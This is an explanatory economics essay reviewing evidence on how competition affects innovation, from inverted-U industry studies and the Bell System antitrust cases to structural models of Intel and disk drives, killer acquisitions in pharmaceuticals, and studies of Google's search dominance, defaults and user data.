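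His other objection is that a change in the American courts affected the British study's measure of innovation, which was a count of American patents. In 1982 the United States moved all patent appeals from regional courts to a single new court, and critics say that patent applications then rose and their quality fell. Correa's *Innovation and competition* (2012), which grew out of this work, splits the data around that date. It finds that more competition went with more innovation from 1973 to 1982, but it finds no relationship from 1983 to 1994 and no inverted U in either period. Splitting 354 observations leaves few in each period, though, so the lack of a relationship in the later years may partly reflect a lack of data.

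The American evidence is inconclusive. Aamir Hashmi's 2011 working paper repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, covering 7,789 manufacturers in 116 industries, and found that more competition went with more innovation. The published version, *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), reported a mildly negative relationship instead.

The working paper had used several measures of foreign competition as instruments, and the published article used exchange rates. When the dollar rises, foreign goods become cheaper in the United States, so American firms face more competition for reasons unrelated to their research. This is sensible, though a strong dollar also hurts exporters, which could discourage research by itself. Hashmi's explanation of why Britain and America differ changed along with his result. In the working paper he assumed that American industries had more evenly matched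 firms than British ones, and in the article he assumed the opposite. The average productivity gap was 49 percent in both data sets, so it's hard to have much confidence in either explanation.

Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found faster progress in both patents and productivity in more competitive American manufacturing industries. Of the three analyses of American manufacturing, two found a positive relationship between competition and innovation, one found a negative relationship, and none found an inverted U.

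The original article drew renewed attention after two of its authors, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, won the Nobel prize in economics in 2025. The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that its formula can't describe a relationship that rises and then levels off, because the curve it produces must eventually fall, even if the real benefits of competition only fade. *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), a post on his blog, argues that the dots on the original graph look like a flattening curve and that the inverted U comes from the line drawn through them.

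Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, then replaced the formula with two straight lines joined by a bend, which were free to keep rising, flatten or fall. He again found an inverted U, with a probability of over 99 percent that the slope was first positive and then negative, so the objection about the formula did not matter much. But his model, like the original, assumed that the curve has the same shape in all 17 industries, and Gelman says the result depends on that. He also did not address whether this year's margins should explain this year's patents, when research usually takes longer to produce results.

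Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", citing supporting studies from Switzerland, the Netherlands, France and South Africa. Griffith co-wrote the original inverted-U paper, so she isn't a neutral judge, but their survey does list the contrary studies from Sweden, Japan and the United States. They also say that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Gilbert is more cautious in *Innovation Matters*. He calls the evidence mixed, and says that competition does more to encourage innovation in firms near the technological frontier and may discourage it in those far behind.

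The rising half of the curve has held up better than the falling half. Some evidence does suggest that competition can reduce innovation. For example, in a 2020 study described by Griffith and Van Reenen, Kang examined every prosecuted cartel in the United States and found more innovation while the cartels were running than after the government broke them up. Kang's explanation is that cartel profits paid for research, which gives some support to Schumpeter's point about funding.

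The falling half of the curve matters less for a dominant firm, because a market with little competition should be on the rising side. Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, made this argument about the mergers that regulators worry about most. Search is an extreme case. In 2021 Google kept more than three quarters of its search advertising revenue after payments to distributors and other search costs, while the average margin in the least competitive British industry was 13 percent. Applying the curve to Google therefore means assuming that it holds far outside the data behind it.

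### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

China's exports grew enormously after it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Manufacturers in rich countries suddenly faced more competition, mainly because of policy in China. Two groups of economists studied how this affected innovation and got opposite answers.

Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied firms in 12 European countries from the mid-1990s. Griffith and Van Reenen report that firms facing more Chinese competition cut jobs but took out more patents, bought more information technology and became more productive. Low-tech firms lost the most jobs, so workers and sales also shifted towards more innovative firms. To check that imports caused these changes, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen used the end of the Multi-Fibre Agreement, which had limited textile and clothing imports. China gained from this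 when it joined the World Trade Organization, so some European industries lost their protection for reasons unrelated to their own research.

In the United States, *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched three decades of patents to the companies that owned them. Firms in industries with more import competition sold less, earned less and spent less on research, and patenting fell in those industries. The firms that were already less profitable suffered most. The 2016 working paper version found that these firms were shrinking their operations both at home and abroad.

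The American researchers had to account for technological opportunity, because patenting was moving between sectors over the same decades. A sector in a technological boom could have rising imports and rising patents without one causing the other, so they adjusted for each sector's patenting trend. To address reverse causation, they used the growth of Chinese imports in the same industries in Europe. If imports of Chinese shoes were also rising sharply in Europe, the cause was probably China's factories and not a failure by American shoemakers.

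Differences in method don't seem to explain why the studies disagree. Griffith and Van Reenen report that Bloom, Van Reenen and two co-authors still found a positive effect when they applied the American method to the European data.

Both groups suggest the inverted U as an explanation. In this account, European markets in the 1990s were less competitive than American ones because they were more regulated and the single market was still incomplete. Chinese competition therefore moved European firms up the rising side of the curve and American firms further down the falling side.

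This is possible, but nobody predicted it, and the margins don't obviously support it. In Hashmi's working paper, the average competition score was 0.76 for American industries and 0.95 for British ones, which would make Britain the more competitive of the two. These figures don't refute the explanation, because they come from different sets of company accounts and Britain isn't the whole of Europe. But they show how much the explanation depends on knowing where each economy sits on the curve, which economists can't measure well.

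Bloom and his co-authors offer another explanation. In their model, a company has skilled workers making a product that China can now make more cheaply. If the company keeps those workers, it gives up less by moving them to something new, because their old work has become less profitable. A company that lets them go doesn't get this benefit. European firms did cut jobs, so this can't be the full explanation, but it would help explain why some firms responded to lost sales with more research and others with less.

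Imports force a firm to improve if it wants to keep its customers, but they also reduce the sales on which it would profit from an improvement. In Shapiro's formula, a firm that expects to lose its market whatever it does has little to gain from a better margin. This is consistent with the American finding that weaker firms cut back most, and with Gilbert's point about firms far behind the frontier.

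### Whether large firms' patents become products

Most of these studies count patents, which is a problem if dominant firms use patents differently from other firms. In *Patents to Products* (2020), David Argente, Salomé Baslandze, Douglas Hanley and Sara Moreira compared the wording of patents with descriptions of consumer goods sold in American shops to see which firms' patents led to new products.

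On average, firms that filed patents went on to launch more products. But at least half of all product innovation came from firms that never patented anything, which patent counts miss. Market leaders relied more on patents than smaller firms did but introduced new products at a lower rate. After market leaders patented, their sales rose by more than their new products could account for, and competitors introduced fewer new products.

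The authors think that leaders use some of their patents to protect products they already sell. The evidence is correlational and comes from groceries and household goods, which differ greatly from search engines. Still, it suggests that studies based on patents may make dominant firms look more innovative than they are. The results from Blundell and his colleagues are less affected by this problem, because their large firms also came out ahead on the expert list of innovations, which included only products and processes that someone had put to use.

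## What do studies of single dominant firms find?

The firms in the industry-wide studies mostly had several rivals, and hardly any dominated a market as Google dominates search. Some economists have therefore studied one dominant firm at a time. One approach examines what inventors did after a court order suddenly weakened a monopolist. Another uses a mathematical model of an industry to estimate what would have happened if the dominant firm had faced no rival, or a stronger one.

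### Bell's patents and the 1956 decree

In the 1950s AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, controlled 98 percent of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. The system's local operating companies bought their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment. Scientists at Bell Laboratories, the system's research arm, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

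The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a split. The case ended in January 1956 with a settlement that kept the company intact. Bell agreed to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. About 58 percent of those patents were mainly useful in industries where Bell sold nothing.

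Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. Patents collect fewer citations as they age, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The economists therefore matched each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations by 1949. They used only patents published before the lawsuit, since Bell might have changed what it patented after being sued. That left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents.

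They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period.

| Citations by other companies, per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |

Citations fell in both groups, but Bell's fell by 0.020 less. If Bell's patents had followed the others, they would have received 0.115 citations a year after 1954, so the actual figure was 17 percent higher. This calculation assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the decree. No one can check that directly, but the groups did move together from 1949 to 1954. The calculation treats 1955 as the first year after the change because Bell had already offered to license its patents in 1954.

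Young and small inventors and companies accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in citations, though they made only a third of the citations. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to trade licences for other companies' patents, and start-ups had few patents to trade.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A company could now make a telephone under Bell's patents, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A witness told Congress there was "no market in which you can sell the product". The version Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues published in 2020 also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

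Bell itself built on its old patents a little less, but that loss was much smaller than the gain elsewhere. Its total patenting was slightly below what the economists would have expected from other companies' growth, and it shifted its research towards telecommunications. The decree gave Bell little reason to cut research, because it could still charge for new patents and regulators let it earn a steady return on its capital. A company that expected to give away its future inventions too might have reacted differently.

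One objection is that the decree made Bell's patents free and also barred Bell from competing with companies outside telecommunications. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse provide a partial test. They already had licences to Bell's patents, so they benefited only from the ban, and they didn't start citing Bell more. This suggests that the free patents were the cause, though a small company might have valued the ban more than General Electric did.

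The decree's longer-run effect is less certain. Other companies' patenting rose by about 25 percent in narrow fields that contained a licensed Bell patent, relative to similar fields that didn't. But that gap began to open in 1953, before Bell had offered the licences, so something else probably caused part of it. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) estimates that the extra inventions were worth up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper bound because the same calculation in the working paper assumes that none of the extra citing inventions would have existed without the decree.

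A later case suggests that free or cheap patents can help a monopolist's direct competitors when they can reach customers. In 1975 the government ordered Xerox, the monopolist in plain-paper copiers, to license its copier patents. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, found that other copier companies then patented more in the technologies that Xerox had to license. Japanese companies did most of the extra patenting and started developing smaller desktop copiers. Unlike Bell's rivals, whose telephones had to connect to Bell's network, Xerox's rivals could sell copiers that worked without access to anything Xerox controlled.

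### The breakup of the Bell System

The government sued Bell again in 1974, with much the same complaint. This time the parties agreed to a breakup, in January 1982, and completed it on 1 January 1984. The local telephone companies became seven independent regional firms. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines, and they could buy equipment from any supplier. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

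Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies instead of individual patents. They counted a technology as telecommunications, and so as affected by the breakup, if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared it with other technologies in the same branch of the patent classification. In the branch for transmitting digital information, for example, error detection was in the affected group because Bell held 45 patents on it, while Morse code equipment, with one Bell patent, was in the comparison group. The full sample had 232 affected technologies and 6,144 comparison technologies.

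Patenting in the two groups followed almost the same path from 1970 until the settlement, and then the affected group pulled ahead. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in the affected technologies than the comparison group implied, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors.

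Other companies did the extra inventing, as the increase is slightly larger, at 20.8 percent, when Bell's patents are excluded. Firms with no earlier patents contributed 37 percent of the increase, and about half came from firms that were already patenting in the same branch of technology. Those firms had the skills before the breakup, so exclusion had probably been holding back capable competitors as well as would-be founders. Inventors also worked in a wider range of fields, with the number of narrow technical areas receiving at least one new patent in a year rising by 7 percent relative to the comparison group, and they cited Bell's patents less.

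Bell's own record is harder to assess, because there was only one Bell. Watzinger and Schnitzer used the synthetic control method, which compares a company with a mixture of others, weighted to match its past. The mixture that best matched Bell's patent count before 1982 was 49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric. By this estimate, Bell's successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than the mixture, a drop of 24 percent from Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more a year of the most important patents, judged by how often later inventors cited them, an increase of 37 percent.

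Watzinger and Schnitzer attribute that shift to the replacement effect, meaning that Bell had held back inventions that threatened its existing profits. Their example is the answering machine, which Bell engineer Clarence Hickman developed in 1934. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought people might use the telephone less if they feared being recorded. This single example from 1934 doesn't explain a change in the 1980s.

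The main objection to the overall result is that other things changed at the same time. The new patent appeals court that worried Correa opened in 1982, software patents had become possible in 1981, and the rules for data services had just changed. A general rise in patenting would affect both groups and cancel out, but these changes may have mattered more for telecommunications. Leaving out software and data patents reduces the increase only to 16 percent. In a sample of 78 companies outside the Bell System, the telecommunications firms also raised their research spending from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983, a larger rise than in neighbouring industries. Companies that were only filing more patents on the same research wouldn't have spent more on research.

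Neither check rules out a boom in telephone technology that would have happened without the breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a list of technologies taken from foreign telephone companies' patents. That shows the results didn't depend on quirks of Bell's own patents, but a worldwide boom would produce the same pattern. The 19 percent estimate may also be too low, because some of the comparison technologies, such as routing in data networks, are telecommunications by any ordinary definition, and the breakup may have helped those too.

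They also studied Standard Oil, which in 1911 lost its last appeal against a court order splitting it into 34 companies. After the breakup, patenting in oil-related technologies rose by about 15 percent relative to neighbouring ones. They argue that an unrelated boom is unlikely to have followed both breakups. The oil result is weaker support than it looks, though. Early patent records often don't name the owner, so the economists identified oil technologies from patents filed between 1931 and 1940. Technologies that attracted oil inventors in the 1930s are likely to have grown in the 1910s and 1920s even without the breakup, especially as millions of Americans were buying cars.

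### Intel without AMD

Courts rarely break up monopolists, so economists often have no breakup to study, but they can use a structural model instead. They write equations for how firms and buyers make choices, find the parameter values that make the model behave like the real industry, then change something, such as the number of firms, and solve the model again.

Goettler and Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011) studied the processors in personal computers. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95 percent of them. Speed tests measure progress in processors directly, so the study didn't need to use patents as a measure. The data cover 1993 to 2004, when processor performance doubled roughly every seven quarters.

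In the model, each firm chooses a price and a research budget every quarter. Success moves its processor up one step, which makes it 20 percent faster. The chance of success in a quarter is

ax / (1 + ax)

where x is research spending in millions of dollars and a is how productive that spending is. For Intel a is about 0.001, so spending $1 billion gives a 50 percent chance and spending $2 billion gives 67 percent. AMD gets nearly twice as much from each dollar. A firm that is one step behind also gets nearly four times as much as it would at the front, because it can learn from the leader. Buyers look ahead too, and decide each quarter whether to upgrade or keep what they have.

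Goettler and Gordon chose seven unknown values in their model to match 15 features of the data, including average prices and how often each firm improved its processors. They estimated that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an identical AMD one, and then removed AMD from the model.

| Simulated industry | Chance per quarter that the best processor improves | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
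|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 | $1,672 million |
| Two firms like Intel | 50.1% | $147 | $652 million |
| Planner maximising total benefit | 86.9% | $44 | $6,672 million |

Without a competitor, Intel would have innovated 4.2 percent faster. Its chance of making a 20 percent improvement in any quarter would have been 2.5 percentage points higher, which adds up to one extra improvement every ten years. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because higher prices would have cost them more than the faster progress was worth. If Intel's profits are included, the total benefit would have been about 1 percent higher under monopoly.

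The result arises because processors last. A person who already owns one buys another only if the new one is much better, so a monopolist's new processors compete with the ones it has already sold. Without a rival, Intel could charge high prices for upgrades, which would make each improvement more profitable. But a monopolist would innovate less than two competing firms if enough new customers arrived who had never owned a computer, or if buyers cared more about speed and less about price. When Goettler and Gordon cut the benefit a lagging firm gets from the leader's advances to 40 percent of their estimate, two equal firms innovated 11 percent faster than a monopolist.

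Their simulations also cover exclusive deals. AMD had accused Intel of rewarding computer makers that used only Intel processors, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle. In the model, shutting AMD out of half the market raises the pace of innovation by 4.8 percent, and buyers are slightly better off when AMD is shut out of 40 percent than when it has full access. But the model doesn't allow firms to enter or exit, so AMD loses customers without ever leaving the market, which limits the results as a defense of exclusive contracts.

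Goettler and Gordon acknowledge that nobody observed Intel without AMD during those 12 years, so the comparison depends on their model being right about how a lone Intel would behave. The model fits the data reasonably well, but not everywhere. It puts Intel ahead on quality in 93 percent of quarters, compared with 83 percent in reality, and AMD's average price at $123 instead of $100. A formal test rejects the model, which they attribute to the industry being too complicated for any manageable model to capture. An effect of 4.2 percent is small next to errors like those. The estimate that prices would have risen by half is more trustworthy because it is so much larger, and the study gives good reason to doubt that AMD sped Intel up much. But a lone Intel would have kept innovating in order to sell upgrades, and that reason doesn't apply to Google because a search engine has no upgrades to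 sell.

### Why disk-drive makers were slow to change

The replacement and pre-emption effects push a dominant firm in opposite directions, and most data show only the net result. Mitsuru Igami separated them using data from the hard disk drive industry, where established firms were slower than newcomers to adopt the next generation of drives.

Three forces could affect the timing. Established firms had a reason to wait because of the replacement effect and a reason to hurry because of the pre-emption effect. Their costs of developing the new drives might also have been higher or lower than newcomers' costs. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated the size of each force with a structural model of the manufacturers from 1981 to 1998.

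The replacement effect explained at least 51 percent of the gap in timing between established firms and newcomers. The other two forces, a strong motive to pre-empt rivals and a substantial cost advantage, pushed established firms to move earlier, yet they were still late. This is about the best evidence available that Arrow's replacement effect can outweigh Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption effect in a real industry. The 51 percent figure comes from a draft of the article that Igami published in 2017, and it rests on assumptions about what firms knew and how far ahead they planned. In a model like this, a firm that misjudged the new drives would look the same as one that was protecting its old ones.

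Igami and Uetake (2016) studied mergers in the same industry, which shrank from about a dozen manufacturers to three in 20 years. In their model, adding competitors increases innovation when there are very few firms and makes little difference after that. This plateau is closer to the flattening curve that Gelman suspected in the British data than to an inverted U. Their simulations suggest that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain. But they also found that blocking mergers gives owners less reason to build up their companies, because they can't sell them later.

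### Drug companies that buy projects and shut them down

A dominant firm can also stop someone else's innovation by buying it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this in the drug industry, where a company with a profitable medicine might buy a rival's unfinished one and abandon it.

"Killer Acquisitions" compares drug projects bought by companies that already had a drug treating the same kind of illness in the same way with projects bought by companies that didn't. Any takeover can disrupt research, so the comparison helps to separate the buyer's motive from that disruption. Projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were roughly a quarter less likely to continue than those that didn't.

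If every overlapping purchase was either an ordinary one or made only to kill the project, the shortfall implies that about 23 percent of them were made to kill the project. Overlapping purchases were also about 23 percent of all purchases, so purchases made to kill a project would be about 5 percent of the total. The three economists estimate that share at 5.3 to 7.4 percent of all the acquisitions they studied.

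Projects were more likely to stop when the buyer had few competitors and when its own patent had many years left. A buyer with a similar drug may be able to tell sooner when a project is hopeless, but the time left on its patent shouldn't affect that scientific judgment, though it does affect the buyer's incentive to avoid a new competitor. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities.

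Technology firms have the same incentive, since any company with a large profit to protect may gain from buying a potential competitor. But the method used to study drug firms mostly doesn't work for them. Drug trials leave a public record, so researchers can see when a project stops, and they can tell that two drugs overlap if both treat the same illness in the same way. Software start-ups leave no such record, and when an app disappears, the buyer may have closed a rival, built the technology into its own product, or wanted only the engineers. Counting closures would treat all of these as closing a rival, and it would miss a buyer that kept the app running but stopped it from growing into a competitor.

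It's also unclear which technology purchases overlap, because a start-up that might challenge a dominant firm in five years may sell something quite different today. *Innovation Matters* describes large platforms as good at buying possible competitors before they are big enough to trigger a review. Gilbert argues that authorities should block such a purchase even if the start-up would probably have failed, unless the purchase has other benefits. But he also warns that the chance to sell to an established company is sometimes a start-up's strongest reason to innovate. The drug study can't measure that incentive, because it follows projects that already existed when someone bought them. So it would be a mistake to apply its 5 to 7 percent figure to technology companies, even as a minimum.

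### Whose innovation each method can measure

Difference-in-differences works best for measuring innovation by firms other than the dominant one. Watzinger and Schnitzer could average over hundreds of technologies and many companies, so one unusual company or invention couldn't determine the result. Bell itself was a single case, so they had to compare it with a weighted combination of other companies, nearly half of which was IBM. IBM had been fighting its own antitrust suit, which the government dropped on the day it announced Bell's breakup. IBM may have changed its research for reasons of its own, which would distort the estimate of what Bell lost. Estimating the effect on other firms also requires a real event, and the result describes only the change that happened, so the 1984 breakup doesn't show what a ban on exclusive supply contracts would have done if Bell had stayed whole.

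A structural model is better suited to studying the dominant firm's own innovation, because the economist models that firm's decision directly. It can also separate motives, as Igami did, and test changes that no court has ordered. It is weaker on innovation by others. In the processor model, AMD is the only other firm, and nobody can start a third company or invent a different kind of chip. The extra inventing after Bell's breakup came from many companies, and more than a third of it came from firms that had never patented before. A 1980 model of the telephone industry with only Bell and one rival would have left out most of them.

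The drug study is narrower than either, measuring only what happens to an outsider's project once a dominant firm owns it. It doesn't show whether the buyer then worked harder on its own drugs. Nor does it show how many projects scientists never started because they expected an incumbent to crush them, or started because they hoped one would buy them.

Studying only the dominant firm can give the wrong answer about innovation. The breakup cut Bell's patenting by a quarter, but other companies' extra patents outnumbered the lost ones by about ten to one.

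## How much of Google's search lead comes from quality, user data and default settings?

Google says people use its search engine because it is the best. Even if it is, that may not explain its 90 percent share, because Google is also the default on most American phones and browsers and gets far more user data to learn from than any rival. These advantages build on each other, but economists and computer scientists have tried to measure them separately, mostly by comparing Google with Bing.

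### Is Google better than Bing?

Google measures search quality with the IS score, which it calculates from human raters' judgments of results. The version discussed at the trial covers the first five results and gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the top result counts for 44 percent of the total. Google scored 3.9 points higher than Bing in March 2022, according to the trial transcript of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023). Pandu Nayak, a vice president for search at Google, told the court that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower its score by about half a point, which is roughly an eighth of its lead over Bing.

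The plaintiffs' expert on search thought this overstated the lead. Oard (2023) pointed out in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* that Google tunes parts of its ranking system to do well on IS ratings and Bing doesn't. Google also collected Bing's results with software, and in one comparison Bing didn't have the user's location, which put it at a disadvantage on searches for things like nearby restaurants.

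Raters also saw every result as it would appear on a phone. An internal Google document from 2020 described Google as "comparable to Bing" on desktop computers. One line in a company document is weak evidence that the two engines were equal there. But Edward Fox, the computer scientist who testified for Google, said he didn't know how large the gap would have been if raters had looked at desktop pages. The evidence that Google is better is therefore fairly good for phones but much weaker for desktop.

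### Paying Google users to try Bing

Many people who prefer Google have little experience of anything else. To find out how much that matters, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). Of the five economists, three used to work at Microsoft Research and one, Matthew Gentzkow, has done litigation consulting for Google. Bing supplied some of the data.

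In March and April 2024 the economists recruited American adults from Prolific, an online survey panel. All participants searched on a desktop or laptop computer, and 96 percent used Google. They installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 kept it for the full two months. The economists randomly assigned the Google users to groups.

| Group of Google users | What the economists did | Bing's share of searches while they paid | Bing's share at the end |
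|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing that bore on the choice of engine | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default and showed them how to set it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Paid $1, $10 or $25 for two weeks on Bing, then asked people to choose again | 31%, 64% and 74% | 22% |
| Default change | Paid $10 for two days on Bing, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

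When Google users were asked to choose a search engine, nearly all of them picked Google, even with the settings page open in front of them. This supports Google's claim that competition is only a click away, at least on desktop, since the effort of switching isn't what keeps people on Google.

But in the bonus group, a $1 payment moved nearly a third of searches to Bing for two weeks, so many people must barely care which engine they use. Others care a lot, since a quarter of searches stayed with Google even when the payment was $25. After the two weeks, the economists asked everyone in the group to choose again, with no money at stake, and a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. The bonus group differed from the active choice group only in having been paid to use Bing for two weeks.

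Two thirds of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and more than half said they had got used to it. People who took the $10 thought better of Bing after using it, but on average they still preferred Google. Their average rating rose from −1.43 to about −0.90 on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better).

Nobody reminded the default change group to switch back, and its members did so gradually. They still made half of their searches on Bing a week after the start, and the share settled at 40 percent after about four weeks. In a survey of those who kept Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much trouble, while 38 percent said they wanted to keep it. Defaults therefore keep some people on a search engine they would rather leave and introduce others to one they turn out to like.

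The economists ran a smaller version of the experiment on Bing users. When asked to choose, 14 percent switched to Google, so Bing's own default also keeps people who would prefer Google. Paying Bing users to spend two weeks with Google made no further difference, presumably because they already knew what Google was like.

For some paid participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the worst first. The share of searches in which people clicked the top result fell by 15 percentage points, from about 24 percent. Bing's share of searches fell by only 3.4 points, which is not statistically different from zero, though the true drop could be as large as 9 points. Before the experiment, Google users had expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as these reversed results. If people respond this little to relevance, an engine gains few searches by improving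 it, so ΔX in Shapiro's formula is small for both Google and its rivals.

### Simulating other defaults

Allcott and his co-authors fitted a structural model to these results and used it to simulate different markets. In the model, 34 percent of users never reconsider their default. The rest use whichever engine they think suits them better, but they may underrate one they have never tried.

If Bing became the default on Google's Chrome browser, 34 percent of Chrome users would use it because it was the default. Of the other 66 percent, 18 percent would prefer Bing once they had tried it, which adds another 12 percentage points. Bing would then have 46 percent of Chrome users, compared with about 1 percent now.

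| Simulated change | Google's desktop share | Change in benefit to the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Chrome users have to choose an engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch without effort | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Everyone pays attention, switches without effort and knows both engines | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
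| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default everywhere for two weeks, then users have to choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Inattention by itself has little effect on Google's market share. If everyone paid attention to their choice of search engine, slightly more people would switch from Bing to Google on Microsoft's Edge browser than from Google to Bing on Chrome. Unfamiliarity with Bing helps Google much more. Google's default on Chrome matters mainly because it keeps people from finding out what Bing is like.

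The simulation with Bing as the default everywhere resembles what might happen if the appeals court banned Google's payments, since Bing could probably outbid the smaller engines. The loss of $73 per user comes from people who strongly prefer Google but never get around to switching back. That figure is sensitive to how much the most devoted Google users would need to be paid to switch, which the economists had to assume because the largest payment in the experiment was $25. When they allowed for preferences worth up to $50, the loss rose to $110. The model also leaves out any improvement in search or fall in advertising prices that stronger competition might bring, so it can't show whether users would be worse off in the long run.

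Both sides of the appeal can use this research. Google can point out that most people choose it when asked, and the plaintiffs can answer that the defaults stop people from learning about the alternative. Allcott and Gentzkow filed an amicus brief together, and Tobias Salz, a third member of the team, joined a different brief from twelve economics and business professors, according to the list in the U.S. Department of Justice's brief.

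### When defaults changed in the real market

Google doesn't dispute that being the default search engine brings it searches. The Justice Department's closing slides quote Kevin Murphy, Google's economics expert, agreeing that the evidence seems to show this. The two sides disagree about how many of those searches Google would have won anyway. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars to the D.C. Circuit*, which supports Google, notes that an expert for the plaintiffs conceded that more than 90 percent of people would pick Google from a list.

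Regulators abroad have tried such lists. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared search engines' shares on mobile devices before and after three interventions, using countries without intervention as controls. Google's share fell by less than 1 percentage point in Europe but by more than 10 in both Russia and Turkey. Their earlier estimates, described in a VoxEU column, were 7 points for Russia and 12 for Turkey, so the exact figures depend on the method.

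Europe and Russia both used a choice screen, so the screen alone doesn't explain the difference. In April 2019, as Decarolis and colleagues describe, Google began showing European Android users lists of search engines and browsers the first time they opened the Play Store after an update. People could install as many as they liked, but the apps already on the phone stayed, so someone could install a rival and still search from Google's box on the home screen. Google was also running a campaign called "Go Big in Europe" to improve its European results, which may have hidden some of the choice screen's effect.

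Decarolis and his co-authors attribute the differences partly to how many users each intervention reached and partly to local conditions. Russia already had Yandex, a large domestic search engine that most Russians knew. This fits the American experiment, in which people were willing to choose an alternative only after they had used it. If users haven't tried the alternatives, offering them a list of search engines will mostly preserve the leader's position.

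In the best-known American example, Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in 2014. Most users went back to Google, and Mozilla itself did so in 2017. Google treats this as proof that people choose a search engine for its quality, and it's good evidence that a default can't keep people who dislike the product. But Yahoo kept some searches that it wouldn't otherwise have had. Firefox users had also chosen to install a browser that didn't come with their computer, so they were probably better than most people at changing a setting.

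### Bing on computers where it is the default

Edge comes with Windows and uses Bing unless the user changes it. Bing handles roughly a tenth of American desktop searches, while a Microsoft executive testified that its share on phones was "probably around" 3 percent. In the model of Allcott and his co-authors, Google has 99 percent of searches on Chrome but 22 percent on Edge. Edge accounts for about an eighth of users in that model but about nine tenths of Bing's share.

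The gap between the two browsers overstates the effect of defaults, because people who dislike Edge or Bing can install Chrome, and those who remain on Edge are the ones who mind Bing least. Two thirds of the Bing users in the experiment also said they used it for Microsoft's reward points. When the economists simulated all Edge users paying attention, Google's share on Edge rose only from 22 to 34 percent.

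Bing has a better reputation on desktop than on phones. Its share of desktop searches is also several times its share of phone searches, and a Google document rated Bing and Google as comparable on desktop. The plaintiffs' theory predicts this pattern, but a comparison of two markets can't prove it. Being the default may have given Bing enough users to learn from and so helped it catch up, or Microsoft may have put more effort into the market where it already had Windows.

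### How much user data improves the results

Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on phones. Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the data that Google collects in 13 months. These figures come from the plaintiffs' proposed findings, in the part called *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, and Judge Mehta accepted them.

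Those numbers matter only if extra data keeps improving the results. Fox tested this in the data reduction experiment, in which Google retrained six parts of its ranking system on less user data, to imitate an engine with about as much as Bing. The IS score fell by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true effect could be zero. The drop equals 2.9 percent of the 3.924-point gap between Google and Bing. Fox concluded that the other 97 percent did not come from user data.

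Mehta gave the experiment little weight. Oard had raised several objections. The simplest was that Google used user data in many more than six places. Google chose those six for their effect on the ordinary web links, and left out indexing, spelling correction and the layout of the whole page. Fox never said, for example, that Google had retrained Glue, a system that combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes to decide whether and where features such as maps or images appear.

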